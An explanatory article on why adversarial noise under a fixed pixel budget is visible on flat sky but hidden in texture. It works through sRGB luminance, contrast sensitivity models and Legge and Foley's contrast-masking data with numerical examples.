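# Why the Same Adversarial Noise Shows on Flat Sky and Disappears in Texture: Contrast Sensitivity, Luminance Masking and Texture Masking

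## What a pixel limit controls and what the eye detects

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone adds to an input to make a model give a wrong output. For an image classifier, which assigns labels to photographs, the change is usually faint noise over the whole picture. The photograph still shows a truck, but the classifier labels it "horse". Researchers keep the noise faint by limiting how much any pixel's value may change. This limit is easy to compute and compare between papers, but it does not determine whether a person can see the noise.

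*The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) reprints a pair of pictures with the same amount of noise, placed in the sky in one and among rocks in the other. The noise stands out more in the sky. The pair comes from a review of vision models that Nadenau and colleagues published in 2000, thirteen years before the paper that launched research on adversarial images, so the effect does not depend on the noise being adversarial. It comes from the underlying picture and the eye. The pair shows the direction of the effect but does not measure its size.

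### What the budget fixes

The cap is the L-infinity budget, and its usual symbol is ε. Write the clean image as a list $x$ of pixel values from 0 to 255, with separate entries for the red, green and blue of each pixel, and the perturbation as a list $\delta$ of the same length. The perturbation is within budget if

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

With ε = 8/255, no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) gives this limit as its example of the constraints common in adversarial research. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) describes 16/255 as a standard choice for ImageNet-scale classifiers. Ho and Wookey list other quantities that can be capped, namely the number of pixels that change (L0), the sum of the absolute changes (L1) and the square root of the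 sum of their squares (L2).

Attacks tend to spend the whole budget. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, works out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then moves it the full distance in that direction:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f, x, y)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. With a limit of 8/255, almost every pixel value changes by exactly 8.

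The image $x$ affects which way each pixel moves, but the budget does not depend on it. Suppose the budget is 8 for every pixel, every pixel in a patch of sky has the value 180, and neighbouring pixels in a patch of gravel differ by about 45. After the attack, the sky pixels are at 172 or 188, and a speckle covers a surface that had none. In the gravel, a difference of 45 becomes a value between 29 and 61, in a patch that was already irregular.

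Fernandez and colleagues ran into this problem while altering photographs to make them easier to find in a database, a benign use of the same technique. They made two altered copies of one photograph. In the first, they capped every pixel change at 4, half the usual limit, and report that noise was still visible in flat regions such as the sea or sky. In the second, they scaled the changes to an estimate of what the eye would miss at each pixel. The largest change was 23, but they judged the noise much less perceptible. This was their own assessment of a single printed example, without a panel of observers. If they are right, ranking perturbations by their largest pixel change can put them in the wrong order of visibility. The capped copy scores better on peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the average squared pixel error (36.4 decibels against 34.4). The scaled copy scores better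 on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns (0.94 against 0.91).

For *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant strengthened a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. On a photograph of a cat, the median participant stopped at a pixel change of 35 when the change covered a central block of 8 by 12 pixels, and at 12 when it covered a block of 101 by 101. Two other perturbations each altered 288 red values in the cat picture. The median stopping point was 62 when those values were scattered at random and 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. This second comparison is stronger evidence against pixel norms, because any measure that adds up pixel changes without regard to position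 must give both perturbations the same threshold. Participants knew a change was coming and decided for themselves what "just noticeable" meant, and the study varied area and position rather than texture itself. Still, a nearly threefold shift on one photograph is hard to reconcile with a single limit.

Researchers seem to use pixel limits mostly out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms of this kind. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception.

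Claims of invisibility therefore need checking at whatever budget they come with. The definition in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* requires the clean and altered images to look identical to a human, and the paper uses a budget of 16/255. Yet the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) suggest that even 8/255 may be too easy to notice. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average structural similarity to the clean originals of 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, where 1 means identical. The standard deviation between images at 16/255 was 0.12, so the amount of distortion varies considerably under the same cap. The paper also notes that such scores measure distortion and do not establish that people fail to see it, and it avoids calling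 its perturbations imperceptible.

### From pixel values to contrast

A pixel value is an instruction to a screen, and what reaches the eye is light. Luminance is the physical amount of light that a patch of the screen sends to the eye, in candelas per square metre. Contrast is the size of a light variation relative to the average light around it. Peli (1990), in *Contrast in complex images*, sets out the formulas in common use, which suit different kinds of picture:

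- Weber contrast, for a small target on a large uniform background, is $C = \Delta L / L$, where $L$ is the background luminance and $\Delta L$ the amount by which the target differs from it.
- Michelson contrast, for repeating patterns such as stripes, is $C = (L_{\max} - L_{\min})/(L_{\max} + L_{\min})$.
- Root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, for photographs and noise, is $C = \sigma_L/\mu_L$, the standard deviation of luminance divided by its mean. Peli's own version is the standard deviation of pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, with no division by the mean.

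The same pixel change of 8/255 produces different contrasts on different backgrounds. Take a speckle in which half the pixels go up by 8 and half go down by 8, viewed in a dark room on a screen whose light output follows the pixel value raised to the power 2.2 (a common standard). Its Michelson contrast is about 34% on a dark background of 50, about 14% on a mid-grey background of 128, and about 9% on a light background of 200. For a two-valued pattern like this, σ/μ gives the same figures. The contrast an observer needs also depends on how bright the background is, so a higher contrast does not by itself make the speckle easier to see.

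Peli's main complaint is about attaching one contrast value to a whole picture. Add a single bright highlight to a dull photograph and its Michelson contrast shoots up, although the picture may look flatter than before. His other example comes closer to adversarial noise. Lay fine stripes of constant amplitude over broad stripes:

$$f(x) = L_0\,(1 + a_1\cos\omega x + a_2\cos 8\omega x).$$

The fine stripes have the same amplitude everywhere, but the light around them varies, so their contrast ranges from $a_2/(1+a_1)$ on the bright bars to $a_2/(1-a_1)$ on the dark ones. With $a_1 = 0.5$ and $a_2 = 0.1$, the contrast ranges from about 7% to 20%. The contrast of constant-strength noise over a photograph varies in roughly the same way. To account for this, Peli computes contrast separately at each point and for each scale of detail, dividing the detail by the local average luminance.

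His definition has not replaced the simpler one. *Spatial frequency, phase, and the contrast of natural images* (2002) compared Michelson, RMS and band-limited contrast on natural images and found that RMS contrast best predicted whether people could detect the images. The study tested detection of the images themselves, not of noise added to them. RMS contrast is a reasonable measure of the strength of a noise pattern within a region, but it doesn't show where in the picture the noise will be visible.

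Spatial frequency measures the scale of detail as the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of visual angle, which is roughly half the width of a thumb at arm's length. It depends on viewing distance as well as the image. In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk had observers sit 50 cm from the screen, which put 30 pixels in each degree. At that distance, a row of pixels that alternates between light and dark has 15 cycles per degree. From twice as far away, the same row has about 30 and is harder to see. An L-infinity budget doesn't account for viewing distance, so the same file at the same ε can be visible at a desk and invisible from across the room.

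### Thresholds and forced choice

The detection threshold is the contrast, or the pixel change, that an observer detects at a stated rate of correct answers. The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an observer can reliably tell from no change. Usage varies slightly. Fernandez and colleagues describe the JND as the largest change that people cannot perceive, while Sen and colleagues describe it as the point at which people begin to notice a change. These would be the same value if vision had a sharp cut-off.

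A forced-choice trial can help test whether there is a cut-off. The observer sees two images in random order, one with the noise and one without, and has to pick the one with the noise. Simply asking people whether they see the noise is less reliable, because people differ in how sure they need to be before they say yes. Forced choice removes most of that bias. Someone who sees nothing will still be right half the time by luck. These guesses make each answer less informative, and according to *Are you sure?*, a paper on visual testing, researchers typically use 30 to 40 trials to measure a single threshold.

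Winkler and Süsstrunk measured how well people detect noise in photographs. They placed the clean and noisy versions one above the other and asked 13 observers, not all of whom saw every image, which one had the noise. A program lowered the noise level until the observer made a mistake, then raised it in steps half the size, and kept reversing and halving the steps until they were very small. This took about two minutes per image. Observers could also answer "don't know", which the program treated as a mistake. This reduced the number of trials but, as Winkler and Süsstrunk acknowledge, made the results depend partly on how cautious each observer was.

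A different design tests a fixed set of contrasts to estimate how accuracy changes with contrast. In *Contrast sensitivity and subjective visual disturbances across the psychosis continuum*, each trial had two 750-millisecond intervals, both with a patch of visual noise, and one of the patches also had faint stripes at 2 cycles per degree. The stripes had one of six contrasts between 0.5% and 2.9%. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each contrast, allowing for lapses, which are errors that people make however clear the stripes are.

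Accuracy on such a curve rises gradually, and the threshold is whichever point on it the experimenter selects. The simplest model shows how gradual the rise can be. Let $d'$ be the size of the change divided by the random variation in the observer's own judgement. The share of correct answers in a two-way forced choice is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, a study of depth perception, sets the threshold at $d' = 1$, where $P$ is 76%. If $d'$ grows in proportion to the change, a change half as large still gives 64% correct, well above the 50% of pure guessing, and one twice as large gives 92%. Curves for contrast detection usually climb faster than this, but they climb; they do not jump.

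Observers still see a perturbation just below the detection threshold in a large share of trials, so "below threshold" is a weaker claim than "invisible". If an observer either sees the noise or guesses, a threshold of 76% correct means seeing it in about half the trials. Experiments that record how often people report a pattern often set the threshold at 50% detection, which is nearly the same.

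### Three effects and an order of work

The threshold for seeing noise depends on three properties of the image and the noise. The first is background brightness. The smallest light difference the eye can see grows roughly in proportion to it, according to Weber's law, and this effect is called luminance masking. The second is the fineness of the noise pattern. The eye is most sensitive to medium detail and cannot see very fine detail, as the contrast sensitivity function describes. The third is the contrast already in the image, which raises the threshold for anything on top of it. This is called texture masking, or contrast masking in vision science.

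They suggest an order for judging whether a given perturbation is visible:

1. Find the threshold on a flat region of the right brightness, for noise of the right fineness at the intended viewing distance. This is the strict case. In Winkler and Süsstrunk's data a uniform grey image always had the lowest threshold, and any picture content only raised it.
2. Correct the threshold for texture, using the contrast already present around each point.
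3. Repeat this over the whole image to get a JND map, an estimate for each pixel of the largest change that stays unseen, and compare the perturbation with it. A whole-image average is a poor substitute, because people do not look at averages: Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers said that they went to the spots where the noise was easiest to find. One exposed patch of sky can give away a picture that is otherwise all gravel.
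4. Check the result with observers in forced-choice trials, on the actual images. The earlier steps rest largely on measurements with simple patterns such as stripes and uniform patches, and a photograph under attack is neither.

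## Finding the threshold on a flat region: brightness and spatial frequency

Suppose every pixel in a patch of light grey sky has the value 200, and an added pattern moves each pixel up or down by 8. Finding the pattern's visibility threshold requires converting pixel values into luminance and the pattern's width in pixels into cycles per degree.

### From pixel values to light

Most images on the web use sRGB, a standard that assigns an amount of light to each pixel value. The registry of the International Color Consortium lists the formula that turns light into pixel values. Running it backwards turns a pixel value $V$ into light:

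$$v = \frac{V}{255}, \qquad Y = \begin{cases} v/12.92 & \text{if } v \le 0.04045 \\[4pt] \left(\dfrac{v+0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$Y$ is the light output as a fraction of the screen's white, which the standard sets at 80 candelas per square metre (cd/m²). A pixel value of 200 gives $Y$ = 0.578, or about 46 cd/m². A value of 128 is half the range but gives only about a fifth of white's light, 17 cd/m², and a value of 40 gives 1.7 cd/m².

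Stripes that alternate between 208 and 192 have light outputs of 0.631 and 0.527, so their Michelson contrast is

$$C = \frac{0.631 - 0.527}{0.631 + 0.527} \approx 9.0\%.$$

The same steps give a contrast of 13.5% around a value of 128 and 34.3% around 40. A plain power of 2.2 is nearly as accurate for the two brighter backgrounds but gives 42% at 40. Above the darkest few values, sRGB light output is proportional to $(V+14)^{2.4}$, so a quick estimate of the contrast from a small change of $\pm\varepsilon$ is $2.4\,\varepsilon/(V+14)$.

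These figures assume a perfectly dark room. Otherwise the screen reflects some of the room's light, and this flare adds the same amount to the bright and the dark stripes. The difference between them stays the same but the average rises, so the contrast drops. Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996), in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, the proposal that became sRGB, put flare at 1% of white for a dim room and 5% for a typical office. The effect on a change of ±8 is small in the sky and large in the shadows:

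| Background value | Luminance without flare (cd/m²) | Contrast, no flare | Contrast, 1% flare | Contrast, 5% flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 46 | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| 128 | 17 | 13.5% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| 40 | 1.7 | 34.3% | 23.6% | 10.5% |

Reflected light in the office makes the three contrasts almost equal, whereas in a dark room the dark background had nearly four times the contrast of the light one.

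### Weber's law and where it fails

In bright light, the smallest increment in luminance an observer can see is proportional to the background luminance, $\Delta L = kL$ (Weber's law). The threshold contrast, $\Delta L / L$, is therefore the same on every bright background.

In dimmer light, the smallest visible increment grows only as the square root of the background luminance $L$ (the de Vries-Rose law), so the threshold contrast is proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. In near darkness, the increment no longer depends on the background, and the threshold contrast is proportional to $1/L$.

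Silvestre, Arleo and Allard (2018), in *Internal noise sources limiting contrast sensitivity*, trace the three laws to three kinds of noise in the observer. The de Vries-Rose law comes from light itself, because the eye absorbs photons at random. A patch that delivers 100 photons on average will vary by about 10 from one moment to the next, which is 10%. A patch that delivers 10,000 varies by about 100, which is only 1%. The other two sources are spontaneous activity of neurons. Activity early in the visual system dominates in near darkness. Activity at a later stage, after the system has already scaled its response to the average light, produces Weber's law. For a pattern of a given frequency $f$, their model makes the squared threshold contrast proportional to

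$$\frac{1}{M(f)^2}\left(N_{\text{late}}(f) + \frac{N_{\text{photon}}}{L} + \frac{N_{\text{early}}(f)}{L^2}\right),$$

where $M(f)$ is the fraction of the contrast that survives the blur of the eye's optics. When $L$ is large, only the late noise matters and the threshold is constant. As $L$ falls, the photon term takes over if it is big enough, and then the early noise.

Silvestre and colleagues measured four people over a range of light levels spanning a factor of about 100,000. For coarse patterns, up to 4 cycles per degree, thresholds followed the near-darkness law at low light and Weber's law at high light, without a clear de Vries-Rose stage between them. For fine patterns, at 8 to 16 cycles per degree, thresholds followed the de Vries-Rose law at low light and Weber's law only at higher levels. The luminance at which Weber's law begins to hold therefore depends on spatial frequency.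 A sky at 46 cd/m² can be bright enough for coarse noise to follow Weber's law while fine noise still gets easier to see with more light.

### Why pixel values hide most of this

If Weber's law held everywhere, the ideal code for brightness would be logarithmic, with every step a fixed percentage of the light below it. sRGB uses a power law, which comes close. Suppose light output is proportional to $V^{\gamma}$. One step in pixel value then changes the light by a fraction $\gamma/V$, so a threshold contrast $C_t$ corresponds to $C_t V/\gamma$ steps. The three laws give different results:

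- Under Weber's law, $C_t$ is constant and the threshold in steps is proportional to $V$. It *falls* in the dark.
- Under the de Vries-Rose law, the threshold in steps is proportional to $V^{1-\gamma/2}$. With $\gamma = 2.2$ this is $V^{-0.1}$, which is almost flat.
- In near darkness, the threshold in steps is proportional to $V^{1-\gamma}$, or $V^{-1.2}$, and rises steeply as $V$ falls.

So pixel values suit the de Vries-Rose law best and correct only partly for Weber's law. Stokes and colleagues say that equal steps in pixel values coded this way look nearly equal to the eye. They warn that a code proportional to light would put mid-grey at 46 out of 255, leaving so few steps for shadows that visible bands would appear. This near-uniformity is probably part of why a fixed pixel budget seems reasonable at first sight.

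Thresholds in pixel steps still rise at the dark end, for reasons that the power law cannot correct. Reflected light lowers the contrast of dark pixels, fine patterns need more light than coarse ones, and thresholds in the deepest shadows follow the near-darkness law. Image engineers include a curve for this rise in their JND maps. The size of the rise depends on how fine the pattern is, so the calculation needs a spatial frequency first.

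### From pixels to cycles per degree

The number of pixels in one degree of visual angle depends on the viewing distance $d$ and the width of a pixel $p$:

$$\text{pixels per degree} \approx \frac{d\,\tan 1^\circ}{p}.$$

At a viewing distance of 90 cm, one degree of visual angle covers 15.7 mm of the screen, or 60 pixels if each is 0.26 mm wide, as is common on desktop monitors. *CSF flattening due to the masking signal*, a set of measurements made for HDR-VDP, a program that predicts visible differences between images, used the same distance and pixels per degree. The calculations below use this set-up.

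A pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels then has a frequency of $60/P$ cycles per degree. Stripes $n$ pixels wide repeat every $2n$ pixels, so their frequency is $30/n$. One-pixel stripes, the finest horizontal or vertical pattern this screen can show, have a frequency of 30 cycles per degree, and eight-pixel stripes have a frequency of 3.75 cycles per degree.

The conversion has to use screen pixels, not image pixels. An image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers, covers 3.7 degrees when each image pixel fills one screen pixel. If a reader zooms to 200%, one-pixel stripes in the image become two-pixel stripes on the screen, and their frequency drops to 15 cycles per degree. Moving the chair to 45 cm from the screen has the same effect.

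### The contrast sensitivity function

Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold contrast, so a threshold of 1% is a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) describes how this sensitivity varies with spatial frequency. Experimenters usually measure it by showing Gabor patches, which are faint stripes that fade out at the edges, on a uniform background and finding the threshold at each frequency.

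For stationary grey patterns in good light, contrast sensitivity peaks at middle spatial frequencies. It falls at high frequencies because the eye's optics blur fine detail and because a smaller area of a fine pattern contributes to detection. It falls at low frequencies because of lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells in the visual system suppress each other, weakening the response to gradual changes.

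The spatial frequency at which sensitivity peaks depends on the light level and the design of the experiment. Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, measured sensitivity from 0.02 to 7,000 cd/m². From 2 cd/m² upwards, it peaked at 1 to 2 cycles per degree. At 0.02 cd/m², it no longer peaked at an intermediate frequency and was highest for the coarsest patterns. Their patches held about the same number of stripes at every frequency, so finer patterns were smaller. In patches of a fixed size, finer patterns have more stripes, which makes them easier to detect and moves the peak to a higher frequency.

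Several formulas describe the curve. The simplest one still in wide use comes from a 1974 paper by Mannos and Sakrison on image coding:

$$A(f) = 2.6\,(0.0192 + 0.114 f)\,e^{-(0.114 f)^{1.1}}.$$

The Mannos–Sakrison contrast sensitivity function peaks near 8 cycles per degree at a value of about 1, so it provides relative weights, not thresholds. It doesn't depend on brightness or pattern size. Barten's model, from the 1990s, includes both and calculates sensitivity from the eye's optics, photon noise, neural noise and lateral inhibition.

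Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, fitted a single model to measurements from 18 earlier studies. It covers colour, flicker and the position of the pattern in the visual field as well as frequency, brightness and size. For a stationary grey pattern that the observer looks at directly, most of the model drops out. Above the low-frequency end of the curve, what is left is

$$S = S_m(Y)\;\cdot\;\rho\sqrt{\frac{a\,a_x}{a + a_x}}\;\cdot\;10^{-(\log_{10}\rho \,-\, \log_{10}\rho_m(Y))^2}, \qquad a_x = \frac{157}{1 + (\rho/0.70)^2}.$$

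Here $\rho$ is the frequency in cycles per degree, $a$ is the area of the pattern in square degrees, and $Y$ is now the luminance in cd/m². The factor $S_m$ sets the overall level and rises with luminance until it levels off. The value $\rho_m$ sets the position of the final factor and also rises with luminance, which moves the whole curve towards finer detail. The critical area $a_x$ is the area beyond which enlarging the pattern hardly makes it easier to see.

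For a photograph on a desktop screen, either castleCSF or Barten's model would do. The University of Cambridge's *CSF models as functions of spatial frequency, luminance and area* compares them on data held back from the fitting. castleCSF has an average error of 2.78 decibels and Barten's model 3.51, or factors of about 1.4 and 1.5. On ModelFest, a well-known set of thresholds from 16 observers, Barten's model does slightly better, with an error of 2.20 decibels against 2.35. According to Ashraf and colleagues, its main weakness is that it doesn't predict the loss of sensitivity to coarse patterns at very high luminance. Ordinary monitors don't reach those levels.

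### Stripes of one pixel and of eight

At 46 cd/m², the fitted constants give $S_m \approx 55.3$ and $\rho_m \approx 1.35$. Take a patch of one square degree, which is 60 by 60 pixels. For eight-pixel stripes at 3.75 cycles per degree, the formula gives

$$S \approx 55.3 \times 3.44 \times 0.634 \approx 120,$$

a threshold contrast of 0.83%. For one-pixel stripes at 30 cycles per degree,

$$S \approx 55.3 \times 8.44 \times 0.0152 \approx 7.1,$$

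a threshold of 14%. The last factor is responsible for the gap. It shrinks with the square of the distance from $\rho_m$ on a logarithmic scale, so sensitivity drops faster and faster as the detail gets finer.

The stripes need one more adjustment before the comparison, because the model describes smooth waves and pixel stripes have hard edges. A hard-edged pattern is the sum of a smooth wave at its own frequency and weaker waves at three, five and more times that frequency. The main wave is $4/\pi$, or 1.27, times as strong as the stripes, so a change of ±8 on a value of 200 gives the main wave a contrast of 11.4%. The finer waves can only make the pattern easier to see.

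| Stripe width (pixels) | Cycles per degree | Threshold contrast | Threshold in pixel steps | ±8 stripes relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14% | 12.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 15 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.1% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.83% | 0.74 | 14 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.0% | 0.93 | 11 |

The thresholds in pixel steps are for smooth waves. All five patterns use the same L-infinity budget, but the eight-pixel stripes are 14 times the detection threshold, while the one-pixel stripes are slightly below it. For the coarser patterns, a single pixel step is about enough to see. People notice single steps as faint contour lines in smooth skies.

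The conclusion about the coarse stripes is safe, but the finest stripes, which are one pixel wide, are too close to the threshold for a firm conclusion. If observers pick the right image 76% of the time at the threshold, the simple forced-choice model from earlier predicts that they would still pick it about 70% of the time at 0.8 of the threshold, where these stripes are. The error of the *castleCSF* model over all 18 studies is 3.59 decibels, a factor of 1.5, which is more than enough to move the stripes across the threshold. The paper compares this error with the normal variation between people, about 3.0 to 3.9 decibels. To fit all the studies together, Ashraf and colleagues also had to scale each one up or down. In the University of Cambridge's *castleCSF fitting report*, the scaling for studies of purely grey patterns ranges from 0.80 to 1.60, so two careful laboratories can differ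 by a factor of two in how sensitive they find people to be.

Many current monitors can be four times as bright as the sRGB reference. With white at 320 cd/m², the threshold at 30 cycles per degree falls from 14% to about 8.7%, and the one-pixel stripes become visible. The threshold for eight-pixel stripes barely changes, from 0.83% to 0.71%. At the reference brightness, halving the viewing distance also makes the one-pixel stripes visible, because they are then at 15 cycles per degree and their contrast is nearly four times the threshold.

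Mannos and Sakrison's 1974 curve drops by a factor of only 4.2 between 3.75 and 30 cycles per degree, against 17 for castleCSF. Using the 1974 curve to extend the 0.83% threshold for coarse stripes would give 3.5% for the finest ones, which would suggest that they were easy to see. castleCSF deserves more weight here, because several of the studies behind it measured thresholds at or near 30 cycles per degree, while the 1974 formula was a tool for judging the quality of compressed pictures. The disagreement is still a good reason not to base a claim of invisibility on the highest frequencies.

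### The same noise on darker backgrounds

The model can now put numbers on the rise in the shadows. These are thresholds in pixel steps for a pattern at 3.75 cycles per degree in a patch of one square degree:

| Background value | No flare | 1% flare (dim room) | 5% flare (office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 128 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

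In a dark room, the threshold in pixel steps hardly varies with brightness: it is 0.74 at a pixel value of 200 and 0.58 at 40. Measured as light, the smallest visible change is almost nine times larger at 200 than at 40, so pixel coding compensates for most of the effect of brightness. In an office, the threshold near black is almost four times the threshold in the sky, and nearly all of the increase comes from reflected light.

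Finer patterns behave differently, with a higher threshold on the dark background. At 15 cycles per degree with no flare, the threshold is 2.7 steps on a background of 200, 2.8 on 128 and 5.1 on 40. This fits Silvestre and colleagues' finding that fine patterns need more light before their thresholds level off. At 30 cycles per degree on a background of 40, the formula puts the threshold above 100% contrast, so no stripe pattern at that frequency would be visible. This result is an extrapolation. Ashraf and colleagues had no suitable data to test whether the steepness of the curve at high frequencies changes with luminance, so they assume it doesn't, although they expect it does.

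Noise in a dark region of a bright photograph is harder to see than these figures suggest. Ashraf and colleagues note that sensitivity falls when an area of different luminance surrounds the pattern, because light scatters inside the eye and the eye adapts to the surrounding luminance. Noise on a black coat is therefore harder to see when the coat is under a bright sky than when it fills the screen.

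### Noise that covers many frequencies

A real perturbation isn't a set of stripes. It contains many frequencies at once, and its total contrast doesn't determine whether anyone can see it. Vision scientists have good evidence that the visual system analyses an image through channels, each of which responds to a limited range of frequencies. To judge noise, one can do something similar:

1. Convert the clean and altered images to luminance, subtract one from the other, and divide by the local average.
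2. Split the result into frequency bands, each covering a factor of two.
3. Measure the RMS contrast in each band within the flat region.
4. Compare it with the threshold at the centre of that band. A smooth wave has an RMS contrast of its Michelson contrast divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so the thresholds above need dividing by 1.41.

For random noise this is easy to do by hand. Suppose every pixel of the sky goes up or down by 8 at random, with its red, green and blue values moving together, which gives an RMS contrast of 9.0%. Random pixel noise spreads its power evenly over a square of horizontal and vertical frequencies, each running here from −30 to 30 cycles per degree. A band's share of the power is therefore its share of the square's area. A ring between frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$ has area $\pi(f_2^2 - f_1^2)$, so the ring from 5.3 to 10.6 cycles per degree has 7.4% of the power, which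 is an RMS contrast of $9.0\% \times \sqrt{0.074} \approx 2.4\%$.

| Band (cycles per degree) | Share of power | RMS contrast of ±8 noise | RMS threshold, 1 square degree | Noise relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 to 5.3 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.59% | 2.1 |
| 5.3 to 10.6 | 7.4% | 2.4% | 0.81% | 3.0 |
| 10.6 to 21.2 | 29% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 2.3 |
| above 21.2 | 61% | 7.0% | 10% | 0.7 |

Most of the noise is in the finest band, where it is below the threshold. The visible part is the small remainder at middle frequencies. Whenever several neighbouring pixels happen to change in the same direction, they form a faint blotch, which the eye is good at seeing. One-pixel stripes have no blotches, so they can be harder to see than random noise with the same budget. Some attacks therefore put as much of their noise as they can into the finest band.

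From the table, random grey noise on this sky seems to reach the threshold at an amplitude of about 2.7 steps, because the band from 5.3 to 10.6 reaches it first. This assumes that the observer uses only the best band. If the visual system combines evidence from all the bands, the threshold is lower. The square root of the sum of the squares of the four ratios in the table is 4.4, which puts the threshold at about 1.8 steps. castleCSF uses this rule to combine brightness and colour signals, but it may not be right for separate frequency bands. The thresholds also all come from regular patterns. An observer who knows what pattern to look for may detect it more easily than random noise of the same contrast, which would raise the threshold for noise again.

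Adversarial noise is also harder to see because it usually changes a pixel's three colour values separately. Green contributes about 72% of a pixel's luminance, red 21% and blue 7%. When each colour goes up or down at random, the changes partly cancel, and the luminance contrast is about three quarters of what it would be for grey noise. The rest becomes variation in colour, which is mostly invisible at the scale of single pixels because the eye resolves colour less finely than brightness. *castleCSF* cites an estimate of about 12 cycles per degree for the limit on red-green patterns. Coarser colour blotches can be visible, and a careful check would compute their thresholds separately. Counting luminance alone, the threshold for random colour noise is about 3.6 steps in the best band, up from 2.7.

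### A larger sky

These figures are for a patch of one square degree, and a sky in a photograph is usually much larger. Larger patterns are easier to detect because the visual system can pool the signal over more of the image. In the formula, sensitivity grows with the square root of the area when the area is well below the critical area, and stops growing beyond it. Shrinking the patch of eight-pixel stripes to a tenth of a square degree raises their threshold from 0.83% to 2.4%.

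The critical area shrinks quickly as the detail gets finer. At 3.75 cycles per degree it is 5.3 square degrees, or about 140 by 140 pixels. At 30 cycles per degree it is 0.086 square degrees, or about 18 by 18 pixels. Enlarging the sky from one square degree to 100 (600 by 600 pixels) therefore lowers the threshold for eight-pixel stripes from 0.83% to 0.34%, but the threshold for one-pixel stripes only from 14% to 13.5%.

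The threshold for random noise is lower in the larger sky because the coarse bands become more visible there. The most visible band is 2.7 to 5.3 cycles per degree, where ±8 grey noise is about five times its threshold. Grey noise therefore reaches the threshold at about 1.6 steps, and colour noise at about 2.1. Fernandez and colleagues saw noise in flat sea and sky with every change capped at 4, as these estimates would lead us to expect, although their noise was not random. By the same estimates, random colour noise at 8/255 is roughly two to four times the threshold on a light sky, depending on how much of the sky it covers.

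Because of pooling, a clean-looking crop is poor evidence that the whole altered image looks clean. The crop may be too small for the observer to gather enough signal, even when the noise is identical at every pixel. Noise in the full image can also go unseen if the observer is looking elsewhere. In castleCSF, the threshold for a pattern at 3.75 cycles per degree is nearly six times higher when the pattern is 8 degrees from the point of gaze, so someone looking at a face may miss noise in the sky above it. But observers searching for noise will look straight at the sky, so the thresholds for direct viewing apply to them.

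## Finding how much texture hides

Noise that is visible on a light sky can be harder to see on gravel in the same photograph, because the gravel's own contrast helps to hide it. Vision scientists measure this effect by adding a faint pattern, the target, to a stronger one, the masker. In an altered photograph, the perturbation is the target and the picture is the masker.

### Stripes on top of stripes

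Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, asked three observers to detect vertical stripes at 2 cycles per degree (the target) on top of other vertical stripes (the masker). Each trial showed the masker in two 200-millisecond exposures, and the observer had to pick the one that also contained the target. The target's contrast went down after three correct answers and up after one mistake, a rule that settles at the contrast where observers are right 79% of the time. The masker had one of seven frequencies between 1 and 4 cycles per degree and one of 11 contrasts between 0.05% and 51.2%.

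Without a masker, the three thresholds were 0.28%, 0.28% and 0.31%. Once the masker's contrast passed about 3%, the threshold $C_t$ grew as a power of the masker's contrast $C$. The exponent ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 across the seven masker frequencies, with no clear trend, so Legge and Foley used the average:

$$C_t = \big[k(f)\,C\big]^{0.62}.$$

The factor $k(f)$ depends on the masker's frequency, and both contrasts are fractions, so 20% is 0.2. For a masker at the target's own frequency, $k$ is 0.0152. A 20% masker then gives $(0.0152 \times 0.2)^{0.62} = 0.0275$, a threshold of about 2.8%, which is nearly ten times the unmasked one. Maskers at other frequencies raise it less:

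| Frequency of a 20% masker (cycles per degree) | Threshold for the target at 2 cycles per degree | Relative to no masker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9% | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1.5% | 5 |
| 2.0 | 2.8% | 9 |
| 2.8 | 2.0% | 7 |
| 4.0 | 1.4% | 5 |

A masker one octave finer than the target (twice its spatial frequency) hides the target better than a masker one octave coarser. This makes pixel noise harder for an attacker to hide, because the noise is usually finer than the texture under it.

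An exponent of 0.62 means that doubling the masker's contrast raises the threshold by only 54%. A texture with four times the contrast of its neighbour therefore hides noise about 2.4 times as strong.

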